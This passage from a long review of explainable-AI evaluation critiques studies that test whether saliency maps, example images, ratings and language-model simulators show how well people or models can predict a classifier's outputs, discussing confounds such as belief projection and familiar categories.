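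Yang and colleagues report that maps made participants less accurate about the images, but they never asked participants to label the images themselves. Instead, they scored the same predictions a second time against the true category. When the classifier is wrong in a two-choice test, any prediction that doesn't match its output must match the true category. The second analysis therefore gives the same coefficient as the first with the sign reversed, and adds no evidence about what participants believed.

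The true category is an especially poor guide to people's beliefs when the images are difficult. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked eight medical participants whether they would certify a classifier of chest x-rays for images like the one on the screen. Participants certified it 25 times when its diagnosis was wrong, and in 16 of those cases they said they did so because they agreed with the classifier. Anyone who assumed that participants knew the correct diagnosis would misread those 16 decisions as trust in a classifier they knew to be wrong.

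It also matters when the experimenter asks participants for their own label. If they give it after seeing an explanation, the explanation may already have changed it, as the neighbouring photographs apparently did in the baseball experiment. If they give it beforehand, the experimenter will not know whether they changed their minds later. Asking both before and after solves this but makes every trial longer. Asking people for both their own label and a prediction of the classifier's may also remind them that the two can differ, which could reduce projection without any explanation.

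Another problem is that a good classifier and a knowledgeable person rarely disagree. The breeder and the 90% classifier in the first table would label only about 14% of photographs differently, or 7 out of 50. The experimenter therefore needs either a long test or one that includes more of the classifier's errors.

### Including more errors

If the classifier is wrong on half the items, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test, *q* cancels out of the formula. Learning the categories then doesn't change the score of someone who only projects, as long as the person and the classifier make their mistakes independently.

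*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) shows how much the choice of items can matter. Lay participants saw a photograph of a dog, the breed assigned by ResNet-34 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50), and the classifier's confidence in that answer. They had to say whether the breed was correct. Some also saw the three most similar training photographs of that breed.

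On a set of ordinary photographs, half of them misclassified, people shown these neighbours were right 56.7% of the time, slightly less often than people who saw only the confidence score (58.3%). Nguyen and colleagues then reweighted the results to match how often ResNet-34 actually gets each kind of dog photograph right or wrong. After this adjustment, the group with neighbours scored 82.9%, higher than any other group and higher than a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level (81.1%).

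Both versions of the score use the same answers. The appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* shows that people who saw neighbours accepted more of the classifier's correct breed labels than the confidence-only group (79.6% against 75.1%) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (33.0% against 41.7%). The neighbours made people more willing to agree with the classifier, which raised their scores when the classifier was usually right. Neither version of the score shows that they had learned to tell when the classifier would fail.

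### Unfamiliar categories

People can't easily project beliefs they don't have onto a classifier, so researchers sometimes test them on categories they have never learned. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested the same participants on familiar and unfamiliar categories. The 96 participants, native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland, judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Half the digits were Arabic numerals and half were from Kannada, a script used in southern India. For each set, participants first saw a typical version of every digit.

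The network was about 96% accurate on both kinds of digit. Ford and Keane chose 12 correct readings and 9 errors from each kind, matched for how similar the images were to one another. Participants saw the digit, the network's answer and the three most similar training images, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the answer was correct.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
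| Correct readings that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people identified | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of the errors (5 = certainly correct) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time on each error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages seem to exclude ratings in the middle of the scale, which were more common for Kannada, so they slightly understate how unsure people were. Even so, familiarity raised the detection of errors by 34 percentage points. The explanations were of the same kind in both halves and did not come close to making up for a lack of familiarity. Every participant saw examples on every trial, so the experiment can't support Ford and Keane's further claim that examples help people judge correct answers in an unfamiliar domain.

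These results are compatible with the barn experiment, in which familiarity made people worse at dealing with errors, because the tasks differ. A person who reads a handwritten 4 correctly will reject the answer "9", but if they had to predict the classifier's answer, they would probably say "4" and be wrong. Judging an output therefore tests whether people know the category, and someone who has never thought about the classifier can score perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of task, so their participants' scores also depend more on recognizing dogs than on having an accurate mental model of ResNet-34.

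The study used everyday ImageNet categories as well as dogs, with 161 people in one part and 159 in the other. The classifier had misclassified two-thirds of the images, and half of these errors were produced by making tiny changes to a photograph to fool the classifier. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
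|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, another type of saliency map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |

The neighbours gave the best score on everyday categories and one of the worst on dogs, where the loss was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate why. A person who sees a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" can tell from three pictures of lorikeets that the bird lacks their blue and orange pattern. A lay person who sees a Gordon setter labelled "Bernese mountain dog" is shown three pictures of Bernese mountain dogs, which look rather similar, and accepts the label. Every group tested on dogs would have scored higher, about 67%, by rejecting every label.

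Unfamiliar categories reduce one form of the confound but worsen the other. People have fewer beliefs to project onto the classifier, but they have more to learn about the categories, and any improvement in their predictions may come from that learning. The leaf task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* has this problem. Most people cannot classify leaves, and the participants saw only the classifier's outputs, never the true categories. As long as the classifier was usually right, learning to predict it and learning to identify leaves were the same task.

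### Planted biases

The wolf and husky task in the same study avoids this problem. Its classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so recognising a wolf did not help much in predicting its output.

Comparing the first and last sessions suggests that people learned different things in the wolf and leaf tasks. The map figures below are averages across the six types of saliency map, calculated from the published table.

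| | No explanation, first to last session | Saliency maps, first to last session | Lead of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 55.7% to 62.9% | 67.4% to 75.8% | 11.7 points, then 12.9 |
| Leaves | 70.1% to 78.6% | 81.0% to 83.1% | 10.9 points, then 4.5 |

In the leaf task, people without explanations largely caught up after seeing more leaves and outputs, as one would expect if they were learning new categories. In the wolf task they did not catch up, perhaps because they kept looking at the animal. The maps directed attention to the background, and extra photographs do not make its role obvious. In each task, all six maps were compared with the same group of 30 people, so an unlucky first session in the leaf group could have produced much of the difference.

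Planted biases have their own drawbacks. A test can show whether someone has found the bias only if it includes cases that break the usual pattern, such as a husky in snow. If wolves nearly always appear with snow in the test, a person who knows wolves will predict the classifier well without having found the bias. Experimenters also tend to choose a bias that the explanation can display. A saliency map can mark the snow around an animal, but it cannot show whether the classifier is responding to the animal's colour or its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

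### Invented animals

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* combined planted biases with animals that nobody had seen before. A program drew two creatures made of eight blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky's movable legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. The program could vary their colour, block shape, posture and background separately.

The researchers biased the colors in images where the legs were too close to the middle to tell the animals apart, making Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. The shape of the blocks also varied with the position of the legs, but it didn't help in the unclear cases. A neural network trained on these images was 96.7% accurate.

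Because the program could change one attribute at a time, the researchers could measure how much the network relied on each. Changing the legs flipped the network's output in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1% and changing the block shape in 3.9%. Changing the background flipped it in 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted the background as irrelevant. Real photographs rarely allow this check, because changing a husky's fur without changing the snow behind it requires editing the picture.

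The main experiment collected answers from 240 people and kept 192 of them. After watching tutorial videos, each person studied one kind of display and marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network:

- The simple comparison display sorted 50 images by how certain the network was about each.
- The counterfactual display showed an image changing gradually from one animal to the other, as the network saw them.
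- The concept display highlighted regions that corresponded to patterns inside the network.

| | Simple display | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

Colour is the best test of whether people had learned about the network. They had learned to recognise the animals by their legs, so those who marked the legs as relevant may have assumed that the network used them too. Nobody had a reason to expect colour to matter, and the counterfactuals raised the share of people who found that it did by 23 percentage points. The counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, which led some people to think that the background mattered. With the concept display, people did much worse than the 50% expected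 from guessing. Fewer than half of them marked the legs as relevant, so a confusing explanation could mislead people despite what they had learned in the tutorial.

Participants had no prior beliefs about the invented animals, but many had beliefs about what a rule looks like and expected a relevant attribute to separate the animals perfectly. One reasoned that colour could not matter because there were both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies. Most participants who thought this way missed the colour bias.

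The task also differed from prediction, because a person can know that colour matters without being able to say what the network will answer for a reddish animal with unclear legs. The researchers chose this task partly because people had found forward simulation very hard in an earlier study. An experimenter could test prediction by using the same program to generate images in which colour and legs suggest different animals, then asking people what the network will answer.

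### Adjusting for what people already know

When none of these designs is practical, researchers can measure prior knowledge and allow for it in the analysis. Before each trial, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the category. Their appendix shows that participants said yes on 79% of trials with everyday categories and 43% of trials with dogs. For everyday categories, participants' judgements were between 0.5 and 6.4 percentage points more accurate when they knew the category, depending on the explanation. For dogs, the difference was never much more than 2 points, and three groups were less accurate when they knew the category.

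Familiarity mattered far more in Ford and Keane's experiment than in Nguyen and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues gave everyone a definition and three sample photographs before each question, which should have narrowed the gap between people who knew a category and people who didn't. Another is that people may say they know Gordon setters only because they have heard the name. Adjusting for such answers would remove only part of the effect of real knowledge. The gap was largest for the map made without the classifier, which makes sense because those participants had little besides their own knowledge to rely on.

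Folke and colleagues had a better measure, because they asked for a diagnosis of every image. Their participants were seven radiology residents and a medical student. The classifier looked for pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. For each of eight x-rays, participants went through these steps:

1. They rated how likely it was that the patient had a pneumothorax, from 0 to 100.
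2. They studied four other x-rays, one for each way in which the classifier can be right or wrong, with its outputs, saliency maps and the true diagnoses.
3. They saw the original x-ray with its saliency map and predicted the classifier's diagnosis on a similar scale.
4. They learned whether they had predicted correctly.

On average, the participants correctly predicted six of the eight outputs, and nobody predicted fewer than five. The classifier was wrong on four of the x-rays, so a perfect diagnostician who assumed it would agree with them would have predicted only four. A regression that included both the participant's own diagnosis and the classifier's output fitted the predictions clearly better than one with the diagnosis alone. So the predictions reflected something about the classifier's answers beyond the participants' own diagnoses.

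Participants could have worked out the classifier's diagnosis from the map alone. The classifier estimates the probability that each pixel shows a pneumothorax, then gives a positive diagnosis if enough pixels have a high probability. The map displayed these probabilities, so a participant could look for a large bright area and predict "present" without having learned anything from the examples. Adjusting for the participant's own diagnosis does not correct for this leakage. The study also had no group or set of trials without explanations, so we don't know how many outputs these doctors would have predicted correctly unaided.

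Folke and colleagues also conclude that the participants' own diagnoses influenced their predictions when the classifier was right but not when it was wrong. The regression doesn't support this. In it, predictions were linked to the participants' own diagnoses where the classifier's output was "present" but not where it was "absent", and the classifier was wrong on half of the x-rays in each group. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain, because there were only 64 predictions in total.

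Even a perfect measure of people's first impressions would not capture what they learn afterward. The four example x-rays came with their true diagnoses, so they could have taught a participant something about pneumothorax and changed their mind about the patient. The adjustment would still use the old diagnosis, and would count any resulting improvement in prediction as understanding of the classifier. Asking for a second diagnosis just before the prediction would show how often participants changed their minds, and testing the same doctors on new x-rays without maps would show what they had learned about the classifier.

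## Are people who like an explanation better at predicting the classifier?

Asking people what they think of an explanation takes a few seconds, far less work than a well-controlled prediction test. If people who liked an explanation were also better at predicting the classifier, researchers could often just ask them instead of running the test. So far, studies have found at most a weak link between liking and prediction, and few of them measured both in the same people.

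### Satisfaction, trust and felt understanding

Suppose someone sees the barn photograph, its saliency map and the classifier's answer, "flagpole". They may find the map clear and useful (satisfaction with the explanation), feel that they now know why the classifier gave this answer (felt understanding), and become more or less willing to rely on the classifier (trust). A map that marks the weathervane could easily increase felt understanding and reduce trust. Any of these can change without the person understanding the classifier any better, and they may not be able to tell whether they do.

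The quickest measure is a single rating. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They told the students to give a high rating if the explanation showed the reasons for an output, even if the output was wrong. The rating measures how well students felt they understood the system's reasons more than how much they liked the explanation.

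Questionnaires, such as Hoffman and colleagues' well-known Explanation Satisfaction Scale, combine many ratings into one score. According to Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, this scale measures an explanation's usefulness as explainable-AI experts see it and is not designed for untrained people. Silva's team therefore wrote a 30-item questionnaire for lay users, adapting some items from Hoffman and colleagues. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "The explanations were useful" and "I understood the agent's reasoning."

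Another item measures whether people think they could retrace the agent's steps themselves. Nobody checks whether they are right, so the item is not a prediction test, though it resembles one and Silva and colleagues call one part of their questionnaire "simulatability".

In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick one. This avoids a problem with ratings, where one person's 5 may be another person's 6. However, one explanation always wins, even if both are useless, and the result depends on what the experimenter asks people to choose.

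### Hase and Bansal's ratings

The table gives the average ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

| Method | Film reviews | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Composite | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | 4.61 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.6 to 1.5 points either way, so the order of the methods is uncertain. On census incomes, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain in prediction accuracy. The composite method had the second-highest rating there, but accuracy hardly changed.

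Across the five methods, the average rating and the gain in accuracy have a correlation of about 0.5 for each kind of data. (Hase and Bansal don't report this figure, which was calculated from their published averages.) With only five methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so this is very weak evidence that people prefer the more helpful methods.

Hase and Bansal instead looked for a link between ratings and correct predictions in individual answers. In the counterfactual test, students rated the explanation of an output and then predicted the output for an edited input. A regression estimated how much more often they were right when they gave a higher rating. For film reviews (640 responses), a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct predictions. For census incomes (515 responses),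 the range was −2.6 to +5.3.

Both ranges include zero, so the data don't show that higher ratings go with better predictions, but both also include a gain of five points per step on the scale. If that were the true figure, a student who gave a 6 would be right about 15 points more often than one who gave a 3, a bigger difference than any explanation method made. Treating the two sets of data as independent and pooling them gives a range of roughly −1.6 to +4.1, which still includes both zero and a sizeable effect. Some students use higher numbers than others, and when Hase and Bansal adjusted for this, the range for film reviews became wider. A rating one standard deviation above the student's own average went with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points. They acknowledge that they "have not shown that there is no association".

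Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether highly rated explanations help people more, because the regression relates ratings to accuracy after the explanation, not to improvement in accuracy. Some reviews are easy to predict, and their explanations may also look sensible, so ratings and accuracy could rise together even if the explanations helped no one.

The other problem is that students rated how well an explanation accounted for the original output but had to predict the output for an edited input, which could hide a real link between ratings and accuracy. For example, the classifier labelled a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that single word. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", and the classifier's output changed to negative. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no information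 about the edited one. A student could reasonably have rated the rule highly and then had to guess the new output. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after students had seen explanations.

Ratings may also partly reflect what people think of the classifier's answer. The average rating was 4.44 when the classifier had labelled a film review correctly and 4.12 when it hadn't. For census incomes, the averages were 5.09 and 4.64. Hase and Bansal report that neither difference was significant and conclude that students rated the explanations as instructed. But the published intervals suggest the second difference was at least close to significant, so some students may have marked an explanation down because they disagreed with the answer.

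### Can people pick out the helpful examples?

Yang and colleagues tested in a separate study whether people prefer the examples that Bayesian teaching selects. Participants saw a photograph, its category and two pairs of training images from that category, and chose the pair they thought had influenced the classification more. The analysis included 74 people, who each judged 67 photographs. Half compared helpful pairs with random ones, and half compared helpful pairs with misleading ones.

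| Helpful pair compared with | Chose the helpful pair | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 53.05% | 51.08% to 55.01% |
| Misleading pair | 64.14% | 61.68% to 66.59% |

Both results are clearly above 50%, but the first is only slightly above it. The average participant chose the helpful pair over the random one about 35 or 36 times out of 67, about two more than by guessing. In the other group, the average participant chose the misleading pair about 24 times. If people either recognised the better pair or guessed, they recognised it on about 28% of trials when the alternative was misleading and only 6% when it was random.

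Yang and colleagues call the first preference "small but reliable", and it was stronger in unfamiliar categories. By their regression, someone who chose the helpful pair 65% of the time in completely unfamiliar categories would choose it only about 51% of the time in completely familiar ones. They had expected this because they think people need good examples most when they don't know the categories.

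Another possible explanation is that participants chose the pair that looked more like the photograph. They could not have known which pair was "right", because Bayesian teaching picks images that would lead a learner to the classifier's answer, not images that influenced the classifier. People who have never heard of a breed of terrier have little besides resemblance to judge by, while people who know what a barn is may find any two pictures of barns acceptable.

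These participants made no predictions, so we don't know whether those who chose helpful examples would have predicted the classifier better, but the study does show that people often fail to notice bad examples. In the main experiment, less helpful examples lowered prediction accuracy on images the classifier got right, so users who pick their own examples might well make worse predictions without realising it.

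### High ratings without an explanation

Silva and colleagues tested how people rate different kinds of explanation when an AI advises them. Their 286 participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 questions in the main part. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and when the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

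Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. At the end, they filled in the 30-item questionnaire, which is scored from 30 to 210, and a standard questionnaire about trust.

| Explanation | Explanation score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to change for the next-likeliest answer | 177 | 64.7 |
| Three similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
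| Relevance scores for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A small decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People who had seen no explanations still rated "the explanations" 5.3 out of 7 on average, presumably because they took the phrase to mean the agent's suggestions. Only the group at the top of the table gave significantly higher ratings. A researcher who tested one kind of explanation without a control group could easily take an average of 5.5 as a success, although people who saw no explanations would have given nearly the same rating. Studies therefore need a control group for ratings as much as for predictions.

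Presentation also matters. A list of probabilities and a sentence about how many experts chose each answer give people much the same information, but the sentence scored 21 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The probabilities came last, yet they would probably produce an excellent score in a prediction test, because a person who sees them can usually tell which answer the AI will give.

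People may also follow an AI's advice without finding its explanation convincing. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to think aloud while they used an AI's suggestions to guess someone's profession from a short biography. Some people saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI. In ten cases, a person chose the right profession unaided, then switched to the AI's wrong one. In four of these, the person disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but accepted the AI's answer anyway. An experimenter who looked only at whether people followed the advice would have assumed that the highlights had persuaded them.

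### Examples that make errors look reasonable

Seeing similar training cases can make a classifier's mistakes seem more acceptable to people. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments in which 349 people judged a neural network's outputs. MNIST is a public collection of handwritten digits. Some people also saw similar training cases, which a second program had retrieved to explain the network's answer. In both experiments, these people judged the network's errors to be more correct than people who saw no explanations did.

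Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) report a series of studies on the same kind of explanation in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. They asked people whether individual outputs were correct and reasonable, how much they trusted the whole system, and how satisfied they were with it. The explanations affected only how people perceived errors, which implies that trust and satisfaction did not detectably change.

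There are two ways to interpret this result. Suppose the network reads an untidy 4 as a 9, and the person then sees three similar-looking 9s from its training data. They may realise why the network made this mistake and expect it to misread the next untidy 4 too, which means the examples have improved their mental model of the network. Or they may decide that the digit really is a 9, having learned nothing about the network and become worse at reading the digit. Either way, they might rate the output as "more correct". To distinguish between these interpretations, an experimenter would have to ask people what they think the digit is and have them predict the network's output for new digits.

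Nguyen and colleagues' dog experiment gives some reason to suspect the second possibility. People who saw similar photographs rejected fewer wrong breed labels than people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

The classifier's accuracy also affects how people judge it. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, people trusted the network less, and found it less correct and less reasonable, once its error rate rose above about 4%. A study that compares trust or satisfaction for two explanation methods should therefore use the same error rate for both. Otherwise, one method may seem better because its classifier is more accurate.

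### Evidence of a link

Silva and colleagues' study offers some support for using ratings. People who gave the explanations higher scores tended to answer more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.15 (*p* = .01). Given the number of participants, the true correlation is probably between about 0.03 and 0.26. Explanation scores correlated much more strongly with trust, at 0.56. Based on the squared correlations, the scores share about 31% of their variation with trust but only 2% with accuracy. The questionnaire is therefore a much better guide to whether people trust the agent than to how well they do with its help.

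Even the small correlation with accuracy may not mean that good explanations helped people answer correctly. Participants filled in the questionnaire after learning the correct answer to every question and seeing a running total of their score, so those who had done well may have judged the explanations more favorably. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the eight groups, including the one without explanations.

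"Accuracy" here also means answering the questions correctly with the AI's help. Participants could see the AI's suggestion, so they never had to predict it, and someone who knew the answers could score full marks without understanding the AI.

Neither the kind of explanation nor how highly people scored it for trust had a detectable effect on how often they accepted the agent's suggestions.

### Evidence against a link

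Chen and colleagues compared preferences with performance more directly, but in only 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half identified professions from biographies. Each participant first did 16 items alone, then repeated them with the AI's suggestions. Eight of the suggestions came with feature weights or highlights. The other eight came with the two most similar training cases, each shown with the AI's output and the true answer.

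| | Incomes | Professions |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature weights or highlights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People did better with similar cases on both tasks, but 11 preferred the feature-based explanations, ten preferred the similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred the feature-based explanations had done better with similar cases. Chen and colleagues see this as a gap between what people think helps them and what does.

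Most people did better with similar cases, so seven out of 11 is roughly what one would expect if preference and performance were unrelated, but it doesn't rule out a link. If nine of the ten people who preferred similar cases had also done better with them, preference would be a fairly useful guide to which explanation suited whom. Each person's scores are also noisy, since one more correct answer out of eight raises the score by 12.5 points.

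The interviews are perhaps more informative. People who preferred feature-based explanations often said these were quicker and easier to use. One participant complained during the task that the highlights made them "think less", but later said the highlights gave them "a picture in my mind" of how the AI might be working. Someone who forms such a picture without much thought may rate an explanation highly for felt understanding and still predict the classifier badly.

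Like Silva and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's own decisions. Two studies that did test prediction measured confidence instead of satisfaction. In Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment, GPT-4's explanations made people considerably more confident but hardly more accurate. In the baseball experiment, people who saw similar photographs predicted better than the control group but were slightly less confident. In both experiments, confidence would have been a poor guide to how the explanations affected accuracy, though being confident in a prediction is different from liking an explanation.

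### What ratings are still good for

Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work suggesting that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. An explanation that people find tedious may work well in an experiment that pays them to study it but fail in an office where they can ignore it. Ratings of effort and usefulness can warn designers of this, but records of whether people open and read an explanation would be better evidence.

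People sometimes dislike the features that help them. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think harder about an AI's advice, such as slowing them down. These methods helped people judge when to rely on the AI but made it less enjoyable to use. A designer who chose features by satisfaction alone would have dropped these methods, but ignoring satisfaction might have led to a tool that people avoid.

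Comments can also reveal faults in a display that wouldn't show up in a score. Several of Chen and colleagues' participants pointed out that highlighting single words doesn't match how people judge a biography, because people look for phrases, topics and writing style. Others wanted to change a detail of someone's profile and see whether the AI changed its answer. Designers can act on such comments without knowing whether the commenters predicted the AI well.

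An experimenter should collect ratings and predictions from the same people to find out whether ratings can ever substitute for a prediction test. Participants could rate each explanation as they study it, then predict the classifier's outputs for new inputs without explanations. They should learn their results only at the end, so that their success doesn't affect their ratings. Some participants should see deliberately bad explanations, such as saliency maps made for other photographs. If they gave lower ratings and also made worse predictions, ratings could at least help researchers reject the worst explanations before running a full prediction test.

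## Can a language model take the place of the human participant?

Testing people takes time, and every extra control group needs more of them. Some researchers therefore ask a language model to make the predictions instead, an approach known as **automated simulatability**. It usually works like this:

1. The model under test gives an output, and the researcher obtains an explanation of it.
2. A second model, the **simulator**, predicts what the tested model will output for a new input, without seeing the explanation.
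3. The simulator makes the same prediction with the explanation added to its prompt.
4. The researcher subtracts the accuracy without the explanation from the accuracy with it. The difference is the explanation's score.

Apart from its cost, a simulator's one clear advantage over a person is that it can't improve through practice, because the researcher can start each attempt from a fresh prompt. Hase and Bansal's students may have benefited from practice when they took the same test twice.

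An earlier form of the test, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2022, trains a model instead of prompting one. A "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", and the researcher checks whether it does so better after also training on the teacher's explanations.

The simulator in ConSim (Poché and others, 2025) needs no training. It reads a description of the task, 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and some explanations, then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier got half of these 40 texts wrong. ConSim is designed for concept-based explanations, which describe patterns inside a classifier, for instance by listing the words that activate each pattern most.

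### Simulators that bypass the explanation

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues reported a replication of ConSim that casts doubt on what such scores measure. They used six collections of texts, including film reviews, news items and short biographies labelled by profession. They tested word highlights and written reasons as well as concepts. The four simulators were open models with up to 15 billion parameters, which answered without a reasoning step.

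Three of the simulators averaged between 64% and 68% whatever the prompt contained. Concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points. Highlights produced a significant gain with only one simulator, and written reasons with none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation than with no explanation.

These results could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators made little use of it. Poché and colleagues favour the second possibility. They think the simulators mostly classified each text themselves, because this was easier than working out what the classifier would do.

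The IMDB film reviews provide the clearest evidence. Without examples of the classifier's outputs, every simulator gave the review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time. Adding examples and explanations had little effect on that rate, and the simulators matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews. They behaved almost exactly like the hypothetical perfect labeller from the barn experiment.

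This can't have happened on the collections where simulators scored above 70% given only the category names, because those simulators must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The simulators and the classifiers are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, so they may make similar mistakes. A simulator could then score well by giving its own answer, even when that answer was wrong.

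Poché and colleagues also compared the predictions that simulators made with different prompts. Any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts, even when one prompt contained only the category names. The other 10% to 23% of predictions changed, but most scores moved by only a few points, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

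For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Simulators scored 71.2% with both methods, which Poché and colleagues take as a sign that the quality of the explanation made little difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the explanation that sounds odd may be the more informative one. A reader learns only what dentists are from words like "teeth". If the classifier really does treat academic words as evidence against "dentist", the second method's explanation shows the reader how it makes its predictions.

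Explanations helped most with a set of online comments labelled with closely related emotions, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators rely on their own answers when the task is easy, but doesn't prove it, because scores without explanations were also lower on these comments, which left more room for improvement. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that simulators ignore explanations altogether.

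### Two attempted remedies

The simulator's task in the main prompts was to assign a category to each text. The prompts presented the classifier's outputs as labels and never mentioned a classifier. A simulator that classified the text itself was therefore following its instructions.

Poché and colleagues told one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, that it was simulating a text classifier and should reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". The simulator's scores generally fell, so clearer instructions alone evidently don't solve the problem, at least for a model of this size.

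ConSim introduced the other remedy, which resembles the generic labels in the barn experiment. It replaces the real category names with names such as "Class_1", so the simulator first has to work out what "Class_1" means and can't answer "surgeon" just because the text describes a surgeon.

When the category names are hidden, an explanation can raise the simulator's score just by revealing them. To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the predicted category. When the simulator was given the real names, this explanation added only 0.2 points to its score. When the names were hidden, the same explanation revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". It then raised scores by 13.8 points over no explanation, more than any genuine method did, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

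The best genuine method was 2.2 points behind, so it must have beaten no explanation by about 11.6 points. When the real names were visible, no method beat the baseline or another method by more than about two points. Most of the 11.6 points therefore probably came from working out what the generic labels meant. Replacing the category names inside the explanations too would not fully prevent this, because a word like "teeth" would still reveal that the category is dentist.

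Poché and colleagues recommend always including a baseline like theirs, along with several simulators and more examples that the classifier gets wrong. They also suggest using unfamiliar or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve itself. Their experiments did not test whether these measures work together. But on two-category tasks, adding more of the classifier's errors could let a simulator score well by always choosing the category it thinks is wrong.

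### How far does this resemble belief projection?

A simulator that answers for itself looks much like a person who projects their beliefs onto a classifier, but the comparison has limits.

Yang and colleagues' participants knew they were predicting a robot, so it makes sense to describe their answers as projection, but Poché and colleagues' simulators mostly had no other agent to project onto. In the barn experiment, explanations also made people more ready to expect errors, whereas the simulators kept giving the true sentiment of the film reviews.

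A simulator may also classify a review correctly partly because it memorized the review's label in training, which few human participants could have done. Poché and colleagues used public text datasets, and they say that the simulators had surely been trained on these tasks already or had learned enough to solve them.

A model is easier to study than a person in one respect. A researcher can ask the model for its own label in a separate prompt, so that the question doesn't affect its predictions about the classifier, then check how often those predictions just repeat that label.

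### Models that explain their own answers

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and several studies from 2026 test whether these explanations help a simulator. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models released in 2025, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven public datasets. In one dataset, the question was whether a patient had heart disease, and in another, whether a person earned more than $50,000.

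A simulator received one patient's description, the model's diagnosis of that patient and a second patient's description. It then predicted the model's diagnosis of the second patient, both with and without the model's explanation of the first diagnosis. The two patients differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Mayne and colleagues took both from the original data because artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients.

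They call their measure **Normalized Simulatability Gain** (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If a simulator's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanations have added 6 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means that they lowered accuracy. A rise from 95% to 96.5% also gives 30%, but a difference of 1.5 points could easily be noise. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unstable when accuracy is already high.

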